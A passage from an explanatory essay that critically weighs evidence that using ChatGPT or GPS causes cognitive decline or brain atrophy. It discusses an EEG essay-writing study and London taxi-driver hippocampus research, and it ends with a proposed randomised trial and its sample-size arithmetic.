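| 3 | 12 | 16 | 16 |

The second row is as informative as the famous first row. The number of ChatGPT users who could quote their essays rose from none to 14 between the two sessions, although they were still using ChatGPT. By the second session they knew the question was coming, and expecting a test also helped some people in the picture-copying experiments by Grinschgl and colleagues. So the first result seems to reflect a lack of effort to memorise text more than an inability to do so.

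Kosmyna and colleagues report that people who used a search engine had weaker brain connectivity than those without tools, yet they remembered their essays about as well. In this study, then, weaker connectivity didn't always go with worse memory. Quoting a sentence is also a narrow test of memory. As Stanković and colleagues note, the interviewers also asked people to summarise their arguments, which would be a better test of understanding, but Kosmyna and colleagues don't report those answers.

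### The fourth essay

The evidence for a lasting effect comes from an optional fourth session that only 18 people attended. Nine who had used ChatGPT now wrote without tools, and the other nine, who had written without tools, used ChatGPT. Nobody knew about the switch in advance, and everyone chose from topics they had already written about.

The former ChatGPT users showed weaker alpha and beta connectivity than the people who wrote without tools had shown in their second or third session. Kosmyna and colleagues suggest that using ChatGPT in earlier sessions had left these participants less practised at planning and organising an essay, and call the harm from relying on AI "cognitive debt".

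However, the former ChatGPT users had *stronger* connectivity than the other group had shown in its first session. This was their own first essay without tools in the study, so the first session is arguably the fairer comparison. The researchers didn't record anyone in the ChatGPT group writing unaided beforehand, which means there is no earlier level from which their brains could be shown to have declined. At most, the result suggests that they missed some of the change that comes with practice, which would be the brain's version of forgone learning. (They did have the advantage of a familiar topic, so even the favourable comparison isn't quite fair.)

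Among the slower rhythms, the former ChatGPT users' delta connectivity was about 45% higher than the unaided group's in its first session and matched that group's level in its third, which doesn't fit a simple decline either. Kosmyna and colleagues take this as a sign that the former users were still concentrating.

In the interview results, seven of the nine people who had just stopped using ChatGPT could correctly quote their new essay, compared with one of the nine who had just started using it. If this is correct, memory depended on which tool people used that day, and three earlier sessions with ChatGPT did no obvious harm. But Stanković and colleagues found that the result is reversed in the paper's discussion, so it is hard to rely on.

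The nine people who switched from no tools to ChatGPT showed higher connectivity than the original ChatGPT group had. In Scientific American's *Does Using ChatGPT Change Your Brain Activity?*, the neuroscientist Adam Green calls this the opposite of what one might expect. He also points out that rewriting an old essay may draw on different mental resources from writing a new one. The study had no group that revisited an old topic with the same tool, so the effects of switching tools and repeating a topic can't be separated.

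### Why less activity isn't damage

Lower brain activity during a task that ChatGPT is partly doing shows that the person is doing less of the task. That matters if the missing work would have taught the person something, but the lower activity isn't itself an injury. Leg muscles also work less in a lift than on the stairs, but to learn whether they had weakened, someone would have to test the person on the stairs.

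More activity isn't always better, either. Kosmyna told Scientific American that higher connectivity can mean that someone is deeply engaged, but also that they are thinking inefficiently or feeling overwhelmed. In the paper, the researchers described a drop in the ChatGPT group's connectivity in the third session as consistent with the brain becoming more efficient at a familiar task, but they described low connectivity after people gave up ChatGPT as under-engagement. Either interpretation could be right, but the recordings alone can't show which.

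The *Your Brain on ChatGPT* team has asked journalists not to use words such as "harm", "damage" and "brain rot" (Willison, 2025). On the study's website, the researchers write only of potential changes that need further study, but the paper's abstract is less cautious and refers to a "likely decrease in learning skills". The researchers also explain on the website that EEG can't precisely locate activity in deep regions such as the hippocampus. EEG doesn't measure the size of any brain region either, so even a larger and better version of this study couldn't detect shrinkage.

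### Taxi drivers before and after training

The best evidence that mental work can change the structure of an adult brain comes from London taxi drivers. To get a licence, they have to learn roughly 25,000 streets and thousands of places of interest, which usually takes three to four years. For *Acquiring “the Knowledge” of London's Layout Drives Structural Brain Changes*, Woollett and Maguire (2011) scanned 79 male trainees at the start of training and 31 men who weren't training, then invited both groups back about three years later.

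| Group | People scanned twice | Training per week | Change in the rear of the hippocampus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qualified | 39 | 35 hours | Grew |
| Didn't qualify | 20 | 17 hours | None detected |
| Never trained | 31 | None | None detected |

The three groups' brains and memory scores had not differed clearly at the start, so the men who qualified didn't begin with a larger hippocampus. Following the men over time therefore gives much stronger evidence than comparing taxi drivers with other people at one moment. But nobody assigned the men to qualify or fail, and Woollett and Maguire suggest that those who qualified may have had brains more able to change. The main text also reports a separate test for each group, but no direct test of whether one group's hippocampus grew more than another's.

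The men who didn't qualify may be the most revealing group for the atrophy claim. They studied for roughly 2,600 hours each, estimated by multiplying their average weekly hours by the average length of their training. They became better than the untrained men at judging where London landmarks lie in relation to each other, yet their scans showed no growth. People can evidently learn a lot about a city without any change that a scanner detects, so they could probably also forget a lot without a detectable change.

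### Why growth doesn't imply shrinkage

The taxi study doesn't support the conclusion that navigating by phone shrinks the hippocampus. The qualified drivers' growth came from roughly 6,000 hours spent learning 25,000 streets, far more navigation practice than most people would ever get without a phone. Giving up an hour or two a week of finding one's own way is a much smaller change, and it starts from an ordinary hippocampus rather than an enlarged one. The men who never trained are closer to the ordinary driver, and their brains didn't detectably change in either direction over nearly three years.

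London's bus drivers spend as much time on the road as taxi drivers but follow fixed routes. *Does hippocampal volume explain performance differences on hippocampal-dependant tasks?* cites research in which taxi drivers had more grey matter in the rear of the hippocampus than bus drivers. Growth in the taxi drivers explains this difference just as well as shrinkage from following a set route, and the study of trainees shows such growth.

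There is better support for shrinkage in drivers who stop working. Woollett and Maguire mention hints that the pattern in taxi drivers' brains reverses after they retire. *Everyday taxi drivers* (Weisberg, Newcombe and Chatterjee, 2019) reports that elderly taxi drivers who were still working had a larger right rear hippocampus than those who had stopped. But drivers may stop working because they are finding it harder to navigate, and most of the taxi studies had fewer than 20 people. Even if stopping did cause the difference, that would show only that gains from extreme training fade when the training ends, not that using GPS makes ordinary people fall below their normal level.

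In ordinary people, the size of the hippocampus may have little to do with navigation. Weisberg and colleagues had 90 healthy young adults take the pointing test in Virtual Silcton, the virtual campus that Topete and colleagues used. The researchers had registered their main analysis in advance, which made it harder to choose an analysis for its result. They found no link between people's accuracy and the size of the whole hippocampus, the right hippocampus or its rear part.

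With 90 people, the study would probably have detected a correlation of 0.3 but could easily have missed one of 0.1 or 0.2. Other evidence is mixed. Two large studies cited by Weisberg and colleagues found modest links between hippocampal size and people's own ratings of their navigation ability. An earlier study by Bohbot and colleagues found a strong link between hippocampal size and navigating by landmarks, but that is a navigation strategy, not a measure of ability.

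Hippocampus size is only weakly linked to navigation skill, so it is hard to prove from a single brain scan that GPS use has weakened that skill. Heavy GPS users might have a slightly smaller hippocampus and still navigate just as well, or their navigation might get worse without any visible change on the scan.

### The comparison with muscle

*The Cognitive Obesity Hypothesis*, a June 2026 preprint, develops the muscle comparison in the most detail. Machines took over physical work, people redesigned homes and cities around the machines, and the time and energy saved then went into longer commutes and more sitting. The paper argues that AI has started the same process for mental effort, and predicts that offloading may produce "measurable atrophy", as disuse does in muscle.

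The paper defines atrophy as a lasting loss of the underlying capacity to reason and solve new problems. It acknowledges that most of the evidence so far concerns offloading and short-term deskilling instead, and that it is too early to expect strong evidence of atrophy because people haven't used generative AI for long enough. That is reasonable, but it also makes the hypothesis hard to disprove for now, because if a one-year study finds nothing, a supporter can reply that a year was too short.

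One of the paper's main examples is that young men's grip strength fell by about 20% between 1985 and 2016. This compares two generations rather than tracking the same men over time. The later generation never became as strong, which is closer to forgone learning than to atrophy. If AI has a similar effect, it might appear in people who grow up with it and never develop certain abilities, while those who learned to write and calculate beforehand keep most of theirs.

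The proposed biological mechanism has the same ambiguity. The preprint bases its prediction partly on evidence that some new brain cells survive only if they are used. Woollett and Maguire describe rodent studies in which the animals that learned best ended up with more new neurons in the hippocampus. If people who offload keep fewer new neurons, their brains gain less than they could have. The tissue would shrink only if they lost cells faster than they gained them, which less learning doesn't by itself imply.

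A brain also differs from a muscle. A leg in a cast does almost nothing, but a driver following spoken directions is still watching the traffic and may be planning dinner, and the driver's brain uses nearly as much energy as before. Training a leg doesn't usually weaken an arm either, but improving one mental ability may weaken another. In *Navigational expertise may compromise anterograde associative memory* (2009), Woollett and Maguire found that licensed taxi drivers had more grey matter than other people in the rear of the hippocampus but less in the front, and were worse at forming new associations. According to *Occupational Neuroplasticity in the Human Brain*, a review of such studies, both grey matter differences were larger in drivers who had been in the job longer. In the trainee study, the men who qualified also became worse than the untrained men at redrawing a complicated figure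 from memory after half an hour.

It isn't obvious how much navigation practice would be healthy. Muscle illustrates the general idea that abilities need exercise, but it is a poor guide to where a brain would change, by how much, or whether the change would be bad.

### Cognitive reserve

Another worry is that offloading could make dementia start earlier. Two people can have similar damage from Alzheimer's disease, yet only one has trouble with everyday life. *Cognitive reserve* is the idea that some people can cope with more damage before their thinking suffers, partly because years of education and demanding mental work have given them better or more flexible ways of doing a task.

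Even a small loss of reserve would matter. Suppose, as an invented example, that symptoms appear when a person's capacity falls below 60 points, and that everyone loses 2 points a year from the age of 60. Someone who starts with 100 points reaches the threshold at age 80, while someone who starts with 90 reaches it at 75. Neither would notice the 10-point difference at age 60, but the second person would have five fewer years without symptoms.

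Žnidarič and colleagues write that habitual offloading "could theoretically deplete cognitive reserve". For offloading to harm people this way, it would have to reduce the total amount of demanding thinking they do, that reduction would have to lower their reserve, and the lower reserve would have to make symptoms appear earlier. The first step is uncertain because an accountant who stops adding up columns by hand may spend the time either on harder problems or watching television. Testing the later steps would take decades, and people have had chatbots only since late 2022.

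Žnidarič and colleagues acknowledge that AI studies include almost no physiological measurements, especially long-term ones, so the idea that disuse changes the brain is conjecture for AI. Even for older tools, a link between heavy use and poor memory in old age could arise because people with poor memory use the tools more, or because of differences in wealth and education.

### A study that could test the claim

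A good test would probably start with navigation, since researchers already know which part of the brain to examine and can use a phone's records to check how people find their way. They could recruit people who regularly drive to new places and still navigate mostly on their own, then randomly assign half to follow spoken directions on every trip for a year. The other half would look at a map before setting off and find their own way.

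Everyone would have a brain scan and a navigation test at the start, after six months and after a year. The tests would be in unfamiliar surroundings and without GPS, to measure general ability rather than knowledge of particular routes. The people analysing the scans shouldn't know who was in which group. A third group could spend the year learning thousands of streets, as taxi trainees do. If their scans showed no growth either, a lack of change in the GPS group would mean very little, because the scans might not be sensitive enough.

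After the year, everyone would navigate without GPS for three months and then be scanned and tested again to determine whether any decline was rustiness or lasting damage.

| GPS group's navigation without help | GPS group's hippocampus | After three months without GPS | Most likely explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady, while the map group improves | No change | Starts to improve | Forgone learning |
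| Falls, while the map group is steady | No change | Recovers | Skill loss without visible atrophy |
| Falls, while the map group is steady | Shrinks | Both recover | Reversible change in the brain |
| Falls, while the map group is steady | Shrinks | Neither recovers | Lasting atrophy |

The trial would have to be large, though scanning people twice helps. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between two groups, researchers need roughly this many people in each:

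*n* = 16 × (1 − *r*²) / *d*²

Here *d* is the size of the difference in standard deviations, and *r* is the correlation between people's first and last scans. If the researchers scanned people only at the end, *r* would be 0, and detecting a difference of 0.2 SD would take 400 people per group. If they also scanned everyone at the start, and *r* were 0.9, it would take about 76 per group. But a year of GPS use might change the hippocampus by much less than 0.2 SD, and detecting a difference of 0.05 SD would take over 1,200 people per group even with both scans.

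A similar trial could test AI and writing. It would improve on the study by Kosmyna and colleagues mainly by recording everyone writing unaided before anyone gets ChatGPT, using new topics throughout, and having some people keep the same tool when others switch. Deciding where in the brain to look would be harder, because writing an essay draws on many regions at once.

Even a successful one-year trial couldn't show what happens after twenty years. Researchers could get closer by taking people who have relied on GPS for a decade and again choosing some at random to give it up for a year. But if the hippocampus grew in those who stopped, it could be recovering from years of disuse, or unusually intense practice could have enlarged a normal hippocampus, as it did in the taxi drivers.
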